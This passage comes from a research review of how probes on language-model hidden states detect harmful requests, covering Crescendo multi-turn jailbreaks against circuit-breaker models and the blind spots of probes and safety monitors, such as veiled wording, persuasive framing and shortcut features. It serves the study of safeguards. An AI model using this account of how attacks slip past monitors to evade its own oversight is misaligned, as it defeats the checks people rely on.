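An automatic grader scored the last reply of each harmful conversation from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as success. Failure doesn't always mean that the model refused, because a conversation can also fail when the model gives a vague or useless answer. The label also describes the outcome of the whole conversation, so using the direction at the second turn means predicting something that may happen eight turns later. It is therefore not surprising that this direction has a lower AUROC than the harm direction.

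The number of turns can also reveal whether an attack succeeded. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tried to predict the outcome of 7,525 Crescendo conversations from text embeddings rather than hidden states. Their classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991, almost entirely because successful conversations stopped after 3.3 turns on average while failed ones ran to the limit of eight. When they kept only conversations of at least six turns and cut them all to six, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns of those conversations, it was 0.61. Hidden states also carry information about position, so a direction that separates successful from failed attacks needs the same control for length before anyone interprets it as a decision by the model.

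Even without these problems, separability wouldn't show how the attacks work. The harm signal could be weaker in successful attacks than in failed ones even if both stayed easy to tell from benign conversations. Comparing harm scores between successful and failed attacks at the same turn would test this more directly. Steering the harm signal up or down during a conversation would test whether it affects the outcome, but Husieva and Alvarez did not do this and describe their analysis as correlational.

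### Hidden states of the model's own replies

An earlier study seems to contradict the finding that the harm signal rises. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) found that a probe rates a harmful reply as more benign when the model is given the earlier turns. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version hardened with circuit breakers, fine-tuning that disrupts the model's hidden states when it starts to produce harmful content. Circuit breakers had cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-prompt attacks to 3.8%, but 54.2% of automated Crescendo conversations succeeded against the hardened model.

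Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a small nonlinear probe for each model on the tokens of replies to single harmful and benign requests. The probes classified more than 99% of held-out tokens correctly. That figure may overstate their accuracy, because the random split seems to have been by token, which would put parts of the same reply in both the training and test data.

They then took five successful Crescendo conversations and kept the final reply fixed. They ran the model on the last turn alone, then on the last two turns, and so on up to the full conversation. Each time, they measured the share of the reply's tokens that the probe classified as harmful. This share tended to fall as they added earlier turns. In four of the five conversations, the sharpest drop usually came with the first added turn.

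Since the words of the reply never changed, the drop must come from the context. Three further comparisons narrow down which part of it matters:

- With the whole history in a single user message, the results were nearly identical, so the division into turns made almost no difference.
- When the final reply couldn't attend to the model's earlier replies, the harmful share rose in some conversations and hardly changed in others.
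- When a direct statement of the harmful goal replaced the history, the share rose sharply in every case.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that Crescendo works because no single prompt supplies an explicitly harmful context, so the hidden states stay in a benign region and the model complies. They also say it is hard to know how much the probe measures the model's notion of harm and how much it responds to other differences between its training data and these conversations. The probe was trained only on replies to single requests, so any longer history might have changed its scores. The neutral filler that Husieva and Alvarez used would be a good control. If an unrelated exchange about gardening lowered the harmful share just as much, the drop would have little to do with Crescendo.

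The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Husieva and Alvarez used directions fitted to conversations to read the model's internal states at the end of the user's messages, which changed as the conversation progressed. Bullwinkel and colleagues used probes fitted to single exchanges to read the internal states for the model's last reply, and varied only what came before that reply.

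The metrics also differ, because AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks tokens, not on its threshold for classifying them as harmful. Suppose a probe trained on single exchanges classifies a token as harmful if it scores above 0. In long conversations, tokens from harmful replies score −1 and tokens from benign replies score −3. The probe then classifies every token as benign, which matches what Bullwinkel and colleagues saw, but the AUROC is 1.0 because every harmful token scores higher than every benign one. Their five conversations were all harmful, so we can't tell from the falling share of tokens classified as harmful whether benign conversations would have scored lower still.

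## Early in the prompt and early in the network

Some studies track the harm signal across layers instead of across turns, and they also describe it as appearing early or building up gradually. Their results are easier to relate to a decodability curve if a prompt's hidden states are arranged in a grid, with one column for each token and one row for each layer.

### Columns and rows

Take a 32-layer model and the request for the nurse's address that ends in "make her pay", and suppose that each of its 17 words is one token. These are nine cells of the grid, with the text that each can draw on:

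| | "address" (word 4) | "can" (word 14) | "pay" (word 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 32 | First 4 words, after 32 layers | First 14 words, after 32 layers | Whole request, after 32 layers |
| Layer 16 | First 4 words, after 16 layers | First 14 words, after 16 layers | Whole request, after 16 layers |
| Layer 0 | "address" alone | "can" alone | "pay" alone |

"Detected early" can refer to an early token, which is a column near the left of this grid, or an early layer, which is a row near the bottom. A decodability curve uses one row. A layer sweep at the last token uses the last column, where every layer above the bottom one has access to the whole request, so the sweep can't show how much of the prompt the model needed. If the user puts the threat first, the disclosure point comes much earlier, but a sweep at the end of the prompt could look the same.

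The practical benefits also differ. If a probe detects harmful intent at layer 8, the software can stop after a quarter of the layers, while a probe that detects it at an early token may save no time.

Most published readings come from token positions at the end of the prompt. *SafeDepth* uses only the final token. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) searches for refusal directions at 16 layers and seven token positions, all of them after the user's request. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares seven combinations of layer and position in Llama-3.1-8B, testing each on datasets left out of training. At layer 31, accuracy on HarmBench was 65% at the final token and 43% at the last user token. On llmail, a set of hostile instructions in emails, accuracy was 29% at the final token and 71% at the last user token. No single combination of layer and position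 was best for both datasets.

The heatmaps in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* cover both token position and layer, with a score for every token at six layers from 8 to 28. But they illustrate individual prompts and don't show how early harmful intent can be read across a whole dataset.

### Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics

The most detailed claim about layers comes from Mohammad and Bayazıt in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo2-7B and Qwen3-8B, always at the last token of the prompt. At each layer l they computed

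pₗ = (hₗ · vₗ) / (‖hₗ‖ ‖vₗ‖)

where hₗ is the hidden state and vₗ is that layer's harm direction. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it lies between −1 and 1. To find vₗ, they started from the difference of means and gave less weight to directions along which prompts with the same label vary a lot.

In Llama, the projections of harmful prompts stayed near zero up to about layer 8, rose through the middle layers and reached about 0.4 or more in the late ones. Those of benign prompts stayed near zero or moved up and down without a trend. Mohammad and Bayazıt found the same pattern in all four models and concluded that a model resolves harmful intent gradually across its layers.

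The projection rises more steadily on average than it does for individual prompts. In Llama, the projection of a plain harmful request increased at 79% of layer-to-layer steps, or about 24 of 31. The figure was 83% for disguised requests, 58% for social stereotypes and 49% for benign prompts.

Mohammad and Bayazıt then built a detector that summarizes each curve in seven numbers, including its final value, its total rise and the first layer where it crosses a threshold. They report the average F1 of several versions of the detector across eight benchmarks.

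| What the detector uses (Llama-3.1-8B) | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Last token, all layers | 86.3 |
| Last token, final layer only | 84.7 |
| Last token, first ten layers | 80.4 |
| First token, all layers | 80.6 |
| Last token, a random direction at each layer | 77.2 |

The fourth row is the only reading from early in the prompt, and its score is suspiciously high. If the first token is the template's opening marker, its hidden state is the same for every prompt, so the detector can't use it to tell prompts apart. If it is the first word of the user's text, the detector has only that word to work with. The choice of benchmarks likely contributes to such scores. HarmBench, for instance, lists only harmful behaviors, so a detector that flags everything makes no mistakes on it. An F1 of 86.3 is therefore less impressive than it looks, and 80.6 at the first token is not evidence that harm can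 be read there.

### Word order and layer order

Mohammad and Bayazıt argue that the curve for disguised requests rises steadily because such prompts hide their purpose at first and reveal it in steps. But every point on the curve comes from the last token, after all those steps, so Mohammad and Bayazıt are treating order in the prompt as if it were depth in the network.

A token's position in the prompt is largely independent of the layer at which harmful intent becomes readable. Suppose the model first computes that a request is harmful at layer 20 of some token. Later tokens can use that result only from layer 21 upward, however far they are from that token. Disclosing the purpose earlier in the prompt doesn't by itself make it readable at a lower layer.

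The onset layers also don't fit well with the explanation that gradual disclosure delays the signal. Disguised requests crossed the threshold earlier than plain harmful ones, at layer 7.4 on average compared with layer 14.2. The early layers may be responding to the unusual wrapper around the disguised requests.

The rise could also partly reflect the refusal plan, which is easy to read at the end of a prompt. Mohammad and Bayazıt tested 200 disguised requests that the models would normally refuse, removing the harm direction at the layer where the curve rises fastest, usually between layers 14 and 18. Llama's refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 61.0%. Removing the direction at layer 4 lowered the rate to 89.0%, and removing it at layer 30 lowered it to 88.0%.

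The direction in the middle layers therefore seems to affect refusal, although they didn't compare it with a random direction. *HARC* also finds that the harm and refusal directions in this model are most alike around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers. Removing one in the middle of the network may remove part of the other.

### Measuring with a different direction at every layer

Even at the last token, a projection that rises across layers doesn't necessarily mean that harm is becoming easier to detect. AUROC depends only on how the projections rank the prompts, so it can be perfect at a layer where all the projections are near zero.

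The curve also uses a different direction at each layer, so its 32 values don't measure the same quantity. Mohammad and Bayazıt checked whether the directions are stable and found cosines above 0.97. This check compared directions only within each layer, using different random samples of the training data. Each sample contained 80% of the data, so any two shared most of their examples.

Directions for the same property can differ greatly between layers. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) finds that most of its steering directions change so much with depth that those from distant layers are nearly at right angles. It therefore compares directions only within a layer.

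Using one fixed direction for the whole network creates another problem. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) compares the hidden state at each layer with a refusal direction taken from a single layer. The similarity grows steadily up to that layer. Each layer adds to the output of the one below, so the similarity may grow partly because the layers are getting closer to the one where the direction was measured.

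In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) used both methods on the same hidden states, taken from the last token of 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts at four depths of Qwen3-1.7B. At each depth, they trained a new probe and scored the prompts along the refusal direction from the final layer.

| Depth in Qwen3-1.7B | AUROC, new probe | AUROC, final refusal direction | Cosine of this depth's refusal direction with the final one |
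|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.878 | 0.693 | 0.042 |
| 50% | 0.975 | 0.854 | 0.115 |
| 75% | 0.978 | 0.968 | 0.531 |
| 100% | 0.967 | 0.972 | 1.000 |

Detection with new probes stops improving at about half the network's depth, while detection with the fixed direction keeps improving until three quarters. Information about whether the request is harmful is already present at half depth, but along a different direction, so the fixed direction makes it seem to emerge later than it does.

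### Models that repeat their layers

Azizi and colleagues mainly study looped models, which run the same block of layers several times. The Ouro models normally run their whole stack of layers four times.

| Model | AUROC after one loop | AUROC after four loops | Cosine of the one-loop refusal direction with the final one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.960 | 0.982 | 0.412 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.967 | 0.986 | 0.486 |
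| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.842 |

After one loop, a new probe detects harmful prompts almost as well as it does at the end, but the refusal direction is still changing, especially in the two smaller models. When Azizi and colleagues scored the one-loop states along the final refusal direction, the AUROCs were lower, at 0.880, 0.887 and 0.966.

One loop is a pass through every layer the model has, so "after one loop" is later than it sounds and isn't comparable to layer 8 of an ordinary 32-layer model.

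### A signal that peaks and then falls

Hoffend found a different pattern in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. The results come from a self-published forum post by a student, with code and data available only on request. The experiment used 300 sets of three prompts, 60 for each of five categories. Each set had a base prompt, an altered version meant to express harmful intent and a trivial paraphrase of the base. At each layer, Hoffend computed

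D = [1 − cos(base, altered)] − [1 − cos(base, paraphrase)]

using the hidden states at a space token that the software inserted after the prompt. A positive D means that the alteration changed the hidden state more than the paraphrase did.

For plainly harmful requests, D rose from about 0.002 at the bottom of the network to about 0.35 at the top. It peaked at layers 75 to 77 and then fell by 6% to 13%. For disguised requests, it peaked at layer 66 and then fell by 51%. One interpretation Hoffend considers is that the model recognizes disguised requests as harmful, but later processing overrides the recognition.

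However, D responds to any difference between two prompts, including length and formatting. Unlike a probe score, it doesn't use a direction learned from many prompts.

Cosine distance can also fall when harm is just as easy to read as before. Suppose the hidden states are (1, 0) for a benign prompt and (1, 1) for a harmful one, so that the second number marks harm. Their cosine distance is about 0.29. If a later layer doubles the first number, the states become (2, 0) and (2, 1), and the distance drops by 64%, to about 0.11. A probe that reads the second number still separates the prompts perfectly.

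In the published example of a disguised prompt, the base and altered versions ask the same question about getting into a car, and the altered version only adds a false system instruction. D therefore measures the effect of that instruction, not the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one. The late drop might mean that the model is by then processing the shared question rather than the added formatting.

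Hoffend lists the missing control, benign prompts with the same kind of formatting. If D also peaked and fell for these prompts, the pattern would have little to do with harm.

Even a probe score that falls in late layers would need careful interpretation, because the model may still represent the same distinction along a different direction. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared the direction that separates true from false statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the model was told to be honest and when it was told to lie. The two directions were nearly parallel in early layers, at right angles in the middle layers and almost opposite near the end. True and false statements still formed separate clusters under both instructions. They found a similar rotation when the model had to tell left from right from another person's viewpoint.

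If harm directions behave the same way, a probe trained on plain requests could give disguised ones low scores in late layers even though the harm signal could still be read along another direction. Hoffend's drop also differs from Doda's because it occurred between layers in a single column, while Doda's scores fell across columns, from the request to the end of the prompt.

### Attention and the MLP

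*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) examines what attention and the MLP each add to the hidden state in every layer, because probing the whole hidden state doesn't show which of them added the information. The paper covers 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each pair is a base model, trained only to continue text, and the chat model made from it by post-training.

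To measure the recognition of harm, they trained probes on the vector that each part adds. To measure support for refusal, they converted the hidden state into scores for possible next tokens, as if the network ended there, and computed

R = log Σ exp(scores of refusal tokens) − log Σ exp(scores of compliance tokens)

The change in R when a part adds its vector measures how much that part writes toward refusal. If an MLP raises R by 3 for harmful prompts and by 1 for harmless ones, its harm-selective writing is the difference, 2.

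Probes on the attention additions had a higher average AUROC than probes on the MLP additions in all 36 models, and the gap was largest in early layers. In all 18 chat models, the MLPs contributed more than attention to the harm-selective refusal signal. Post-training increased this refusal signal in every base-chat pair, but the harm signal was already present in the base models, and post-training did not systematically make it easier to decode.

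Part of the attention result follows from how transformers work. Weng and colleagues read the chat models' internal states just before the answer, usually at a formatting token that is the same for every prompt, so any difference between prompts must first reach that position through attention. Attention may be collecting information from separate words, or copying a harm signal the model has already computed at the end of the request. Readings at that position can't distinguish the two.

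To test whether the two stages are connected, they also moved attention additions between paired harmful and harmless prompts, which shifted R. In three models, restoring the original MLP additions in later layers undid 26.5% to 82.8% of the shift. Restoring the attention additions in the same layers undid at most 19.2%, and in two of the models it increased the shift.

It is less certain which layers do the refusal writing. In the main comparison, the final quarter of the network supplied a median of 23% of the positive MLP writing in base models and 64% in chat models, but the two kinds of model received different templates. When Weng and colleagues gave six pairs of base and chat models identical text, post-training still increased the writing in all six, but the final quarter's share rose in only two.

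In six models that can reason before answering, harm could be read from the internal states throughout the reasoning, but the models wrote a strong refusal signal into those states only just before the visible answer. Late layers may therefore contain less of the refusal signal in the middle of a prompt than at its end, although Weng and colleagues did not measure those layers mid-prompt.

### Adding layers to a decodability curve

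Results that compare layers can help researchers choose which layer to probe. David and Fomin read their probes about two thirds of the way up the network, where they say harmful and benign prompts are easiest to separate. For posts about self-harm, *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) finds the best probes at 93% to 97% of the depth. Both results are for complete texts, and the best layer for a prefix may be different. If it is, a curve from a single layer could show harmful intent becoming readable late only because that layer is a poor choice for the early tokens.

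The bottom row also helps show whether detection depends on context. A hidden state at layer 0 depends only on the current token, so a probe there can only classify single words. If it detects harm at "pay", the training data link that word with harmful prompts, and the model may not have connected it with the nurse at all. If detection at "pay" begins only at layer 12, the model probably needed context. Researchers could align prompts on their disclosure points and measure how many layers the model needs after the decisive word arrives.

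But a layer sweep at the end of a prompt can't show when that word arrived. A probe could reach an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 12 of the last token whether harm became readable at the fourth word or only at the last. Distinguishing these cases requires probes at earlier tokens, with a text baseline for each position. For 50-token prompts and a 32-layer model, the full grid has 1,600 cells, so choosing the cell on separate data matters even more than in a layer sweep.

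## Whether the probe reads harm, wording or the model's own decision

A probe can separate harmful prompts from benign ones for at least three reasons, whichever token or layer it reads:

- The model has judged the request in a way that goes beyond the text. Everything a model knows about a request comes from its words, so "beyond the text" means beyond what a text classifier could learn from the same examples.
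- The harmful prompts use different wording, which any text classifier could pick up.
- The model is about to refuse, and the probe reads the refusal plan.

On AdvBench and Alpaca, a probe would have an AUROC near 1 whether it read harm, wording or the model's own decision. Telling these apart requires tests where the results would differ among the three. Most of the predictions below come from Mishra and colleagues.

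| Test | Judgment beyond the text | Wording | Refusal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the probe with a text classifier trained on the same prompts | Probe wins | Tie | No clear prediction |
| Reword prompts without changing their meaning | Scores hold | Scores change | Scores change if the refusals do |
| Find prompts that one model refuses and another answers | Scores ignore who refuses | Scores ignore who refuses | Each model's scores follow its own refusals |
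| Compare the probe with the model's refusals at equal false alarms | Probe wins | Tie or worse | Probe can win |
| Train on more prompts labeled for harm | Helps | Helps, up to the level of a good text classifier | Hurts |

A real probe may mix these. Mishra and colleagues write its score for a prompt x as

s(x) = a · J(x) + b · P(x) + noise

where J is the model's judgment of the request and P is its tendency to refuse. Nobody can solve for a and b directly, because the model forms its plan from the same request that it judges. But a probe with a large b is a poor check on the model even if it is accurate, since anything that talks the model out of refusing will also lower the probe's score.

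### New datasets and harmless rewrites

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the wording explanation on seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their probes read the last token at the last layer. They trained each probe on Alpaca and one set of harmful questions, then tested it on prompts from other datasets.

| Model and harmful training set | Same datasets | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
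|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

The figures are shares of prompts classified correctly, so 0.4% on AdvBench means that the probe called nearly all of the harmful prompts benign. One likely cause is that the harmful training prompts were mostly questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of commands. A probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would call the AdvBench prompts benign. The accuracies also depend on a threshold, and the probes may have ranked harmful prompts better than these figures suggest.

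A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was right 84% to 100% of the time when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. This shows that wording alone is enough to do well on such data, but it doesn't show that the probes rely on wording.

To test that, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt and keep its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts as benign. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as benign. The content was harmless both times, so the change in phrasing must explain the difference.

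Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn instruction patterns, which are typical ways of phrasing a harmful request. But their probes also classified most unfamiliar harmful prompts as benign, so they may classify any unfamiliar text as benign. Paraphrasing the harmful originals too would show whether the probes still detect harm in new phrasing.

The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe XSTest prompts, which use words such as "kill" harmlessly. This is evidence that the probes respond to trigger words.

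Probes at the first layer were right 94% to 98% of the time on familiar datasets, although the model had barely begun to combine the last token with the rest of the prompt. Success on those datasets therefore can't require much understanding of the request. On AdvBench, accuracy fell to between 23% and 33%, about as far as it fell at later layers.

### Prompts that share their alarming words or their topic

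If a probe detected only wording, it would do no better than a text classifier on harmful and harmless prompts that contain the same alarming words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compared a probe with a text classifier on XSTest, testing both only on types of prompt that neither had trained on, so neither could memorize how a particular alarming word was used.

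On XSTest, the probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 across four base models, while the best text classifier had 0.728. Base models have not yet been trained as chat assistants, so the gap is unlikely to come from a plan to refuse. On another benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes fell to between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier to 0.640. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's advantage over the text classifier there was only 0.03.

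The text classifier counted short sequences of characters and learned from 450 prompts. It could learn that Python is a programming language only if those prompts showed it. The gap on XSTest may therefore come from general knowledge of language, which a classifier built on a pretrained text model would also have.

The main test in *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) instead keeps the topic constant within each of 70 pairs of requests. One request in each pair is harmful and the other is legitimate, such as deploying malware and analyzing it after an attack. For five models, Schwarz trained difference-of-means directions on AdvBench and Alpaca, then applied them unchanged to the pairs.

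| | AdvBench against safe XSTest prompts | Same-topic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, hidden states | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| AUROC, word and character counts | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 |
| Harmless prompts flagged, hidden states | 0%–1.2% | 69%–99% |

The directions still scored the harmful request above its harmless twin in 83% to 93% of pairs. This can happen alongside a much lower AUROC if the topic moves both scores. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 8 in a pair about malware, and 5 and 4 in a pair about lock picking. Each harmful request scores above its twin, but the harmful lock-picking request scores below the harmless malware request. The AUROC is 3/4, and no threshold separates the two classes. Comparing such a probe's scores can show which of two requests on a topic is worse, but each score mostly reflects how dangerous the topic is.

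Probes on hidden states transferred to the matched pairs better than word counts, which fell almost to chance. That counts against the simplest version of the wording explanation. When Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs, they reached 0.980 to 0.995, compared with 0.908 to 0.955 for text classifiers trained on matched pairs. Adding hidden states to those text classifiers brought no measurable gain. So a simple classifier could learn the distinction from the wording alone when trained on matched pairs. Language models wrote the pairs, which may have made the distinction easier to learn if they used stock phrases for the legitimate requests.

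### Two models that disagree

None of these tests separates a judgment of harm from a plan to refuse. Mishra and colleagues separate the two by using prompts that some models refuse and others answer. For example, model A might refuse prompts 1 and 2 and answer prompts 3 and 4, while model B does the opposite.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused by | A | A | B | B |
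| Score from a text classifier | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Score from a probe of A's refusal plan | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Score from a probe of B's refusal plan | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's score picks out the prompts that A refused, and π_BA the same for B. The disagreement statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

The text classifier gives each prompt the same score for both models. Prompts 1 and 2 score higher than prompts 3 and 4 in three of four comparisons, so π_AB is 0.75, π_BA is 0.25 and Π is zero. Any score that doesn't depend on the model gives a Π of zero, because ranking A's refusals higher means ranking B's lower by the same amount. The two plan probes each rank all of their own model's refusals above the other prompts, so their Π is 1 + 1 − 1, or 1.

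Real refusal labels are noisy, so even a direct reading of the model's plan has a Π below 1. As a reference, Mishra and colleagues used the probability that a model's reply begins with a typical refusal opening such as "Sorry". That probability had a Π of 0.45 on their 1,048 prompts.

For Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built from average hidden states, Π was +0.04 at the instruction token and +0.23 at the template token. These are medians over the 78 pairs of 13 models. Mishra and colleagues left out two other models because most of those models' refusal labels on the disputed prompts were wrong.

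The value at the instruction token is small but not zero, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.06. In six models, the score at this token helped predict which harmless prompts that model would refuse, even among prompts that equally many other models refused. An independent monitor would be most useful in these cases.

At the template token, Latent Guard's layer-by-layer readings from the first 40% of the network are as weakly linked to the model's decision as its readings at the instruction token. The link starts to strengthen at 40% to 50% of the network's depth, roughly layers 13 to 16 of a 32-layer model, and is strongest near the final layers.

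A low Π rules out a plan specific to one model, but not one that all the models share. If safety training had taught every model to refuse at the same words, a probe of that common tendency would also have a Π of zero. A low Π also doesn't show whether the probe is reading a judgment that goes beyond the text or a response to wording.

### Detection at the model's own false-alarm rate

A model's refusals already work as a harm detector, so a probe is more useful than refusals if it catches more harmful prompts without raising more false alarms. Mishra and colleagues compared the two methods on 2,248 reworded prompts. The 1,712 harmful prompts used misspellings, slang, technical terms, persuasive arguments or disguises. The 536 harmless prompts used similar disguises or included a violent-sounding word in an ordinary instruction.

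The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts, or about 24. For each model, the researchers set every detector's threshold so that the detector flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused.

| Detector | Training examples per class | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, instruction token | 100 | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard, template token | 100 | 43.9% |
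| Linear probe, instruction token | 2,000 | 31.5% |
| Word-count classifier | 2,000 | 23.9% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 2,000 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | – | 39.5% |

At the instruction token, Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the models' own refusals in 13 of 15 models, and more in none. The linear probe did about as well as the refusals and as the embedding classifier, which doesn't use the model's hidden states. This result would be expected if the probe reads the prompt's wording.

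At the template token, Latent Guard did better than the model's own refusals in 12 models and worse in none. The median per-model gain was 7.4 percentage points, less than the difference between the two medians in the table.

A probe that reads the model's plan to refuse can catch more harmful prompts than the refusals themselves do. A prompt is counted as either refused or answered, but the plan varies in strength, so the probe can also flag prompts that the model almost refused. In a typical model, Latent Guard missed 6% of the harmful prompts that the model refused, which lowered the share of harmful prompts caught by about 2 percentage points compared with the refusals. It also flagged 18% of the harmful prompts that the model answered, which raised that share by about 12 points.

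Many of the replies counted as answers did not really comply. Mishra and colleagues read the openings of twelve such replies. Two were refusals in unusual words, about half hedged or gave a sanitized answer, and three or four complied outright. So part of the gain came from refusals that the phrase search had missed.

Two further results support the view that the template-token probe reads the model's own decision. At that token, Latent Guard caught only 0.3 percentage points more on the same prompts than a direction built with Arditi and colleagues' method for finding the refusal direction. A linear probe at that token also got worse when it was trained on more harm labels.

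| Examples per class | Gain over the model's refusals | Π |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +8.2 points | 0.25 |
| 500 | +3.2 points | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | −2.5 points | 0.12 |

More examples should improve a probe that reads harm. Here they seem to have made the probe rely less on the model's plan to refuse, and it lost its advantage when that happened.

The same pattern held across 38 detectors that varied in method, training set and which of the two positions they read. On the reworded prompts, detectors with a Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points over the refusals, while those with 0.25 or more gained 4 to 10 points. Latent Guard's Π values on these prompts were 0.05 and 0.42. The pattern was weaker among detectors that read the same position, so something else about the template token may contribute.

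*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) gives a simpler reason why monitors and refusals agree, which is that both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. A bluntly worded request triggers both, while a veiled one triggers neither. Changing only the representation of explicitness inside one safety classifier changed its verdicts. The explanation fits the instruction token well, where a probe can agree with the refusals without reading the plan. The experiment used a single target model, and one of its explicitness levels had only 12 answered requests.

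### Where hidden states had an advantage

Mishra and colleagues found two exceptions that favor hidden states. One is persuasive framing, in which an argument makes a harmful request seem legitimate. On such prompts, a linear probe at the instruction token outperformed the embedding classifier in all 15 models, with an AUROC 0.11 higher, but it needed 2,000 examples per class. Latent Guard's AUROC fell by 0.10 to 0.37 when the researchers added the framing, and more data didn't fix this.

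The other exception is alarming but harmless wording. When the researchers set the threshold using only harmless prompts with such wording, probes trained on 2,000 examples per class caught 47 to 57 percentage points more harmful prompts than the refusals did. The strongest embedding classifier, trained on the same examples, gained only 3.4 points. The probes evidently learned something about alarming words that the embeddings didn't provide.

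At the threshold that produced this gain, the linear probe at the instruction token also flagged 59% of the harmless prompts in jailbreak-style disguises, while the models refused 4% of them. When the threshold was set on the disguised prompts instead, the probe did worse than the refusals. Alarming words triggered the probe less often, but it was no better at distinguishing harmless disguised requests from harmful ones.

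Neither exception proves that the model's judgment goes beyond the text, because the embeddings come from a much smaller network and a stronger text model may extract the same information. Mishra and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions about a text with a probability. They gave it the prompt, a written definition of harm and a fixed set of examples. Its AUROC on the reworded prompts was 0.90, higher than that of every probe, and it caught 66.8% of the harmful ones at the matched false-alarm rate. The probes therefore missed a good deal of evidence in the text.

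### Results that would change the conclusion

Mishra and colleagues list four results that would contradict their interpretation. All of them require someone to judge each full reply, instead of searching it for refusal phrases:

- At the template token, a probe trained on harm labels beats the probes of the refusal plan.
- The answered prompts that template-token probes flag turn out to be cases of full compliance.
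- A harm signal remains at the template token after accounting for the judged refusals and for how many other models refuse the prompt.
- A probe at the instruction token catches more than the judged refusals do.

Better labels would probably count more replies as refusals, which would make the last result harder to achieve.

The study also leaves several kinds of probe untested, including any that pool the whole prompt. It covers only two positions, so it would miss a judgment spread over several tokens. The comparison at matched false-alarm rates depends on about 24 harmless prompts per model. Language models wrote and checked the harmless prompts that sound alarming, with almost no human review. The study tested only open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

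### Recognizing the prompt instead of the harm

If researchers train and test a probe on different versions of the same prompts, the probe may also score well by matching each test prompt to its training version and reusing the label.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found this error in their own work. They fitted a harm direction to the hidden states of 100 harmful and 100 benign plain-text prompts. When they applied it to re-encoded versions of the same prompts, it separated harmful from benign almost perfectly in four models. This looked like strong evidence that the models represent harm the same way whatever form a request takes.

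But when a model can decode an altered prompt, its hidden state resembles the one for the original. With thousands of numbers per hidden state and only 200 prompts, a direction can fit the individual prompts closely and then give each altered version roughly the same score as its original. Zhang and colleagues withdrew the result after they repeated the test on prompts left out of the fitting and the AUROC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811. With equal amounts of training data, the AUROC was 0.19 to 0.38 higher when the fitting had included the originals of the test prompts.

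Their usual checks had not caught the problem. A probe that has memorized the real labels still beats probes trained on shuffled labels, so it passes a shuffled-label test. They had also compared the score with a baseline from encodings that the models couldn't decode. But when a model can't decode a prompt, its internal state no longer resembles the one for the original prompt, so the baseline barely reflects the error.

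Testing on prefixes carries the same risk, because a probe trained on complete prompts may recognize the beginnings of those prompts. Length was another shortcut in this dataset. Harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and benign ones 74, and length alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.654.

### What can produce an early onset

XSTest contrasts "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?". Both begin with the same five words, so with causal attention any probe must give them the same score at "kill". If the probe fires there, its onset for the harmful question is the fourth word, two words before the disclosure point. But it also fires at that word in the harmless question, so it has not detected that the user wants to hurt someone.

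If "kill" appears only in the harmful prompts of a dataset, testing on that dataset would not reveal that a probe is detecting the word rather than the intent. The curve would rise at "kill", the fourth word, and look like early detection of intent.

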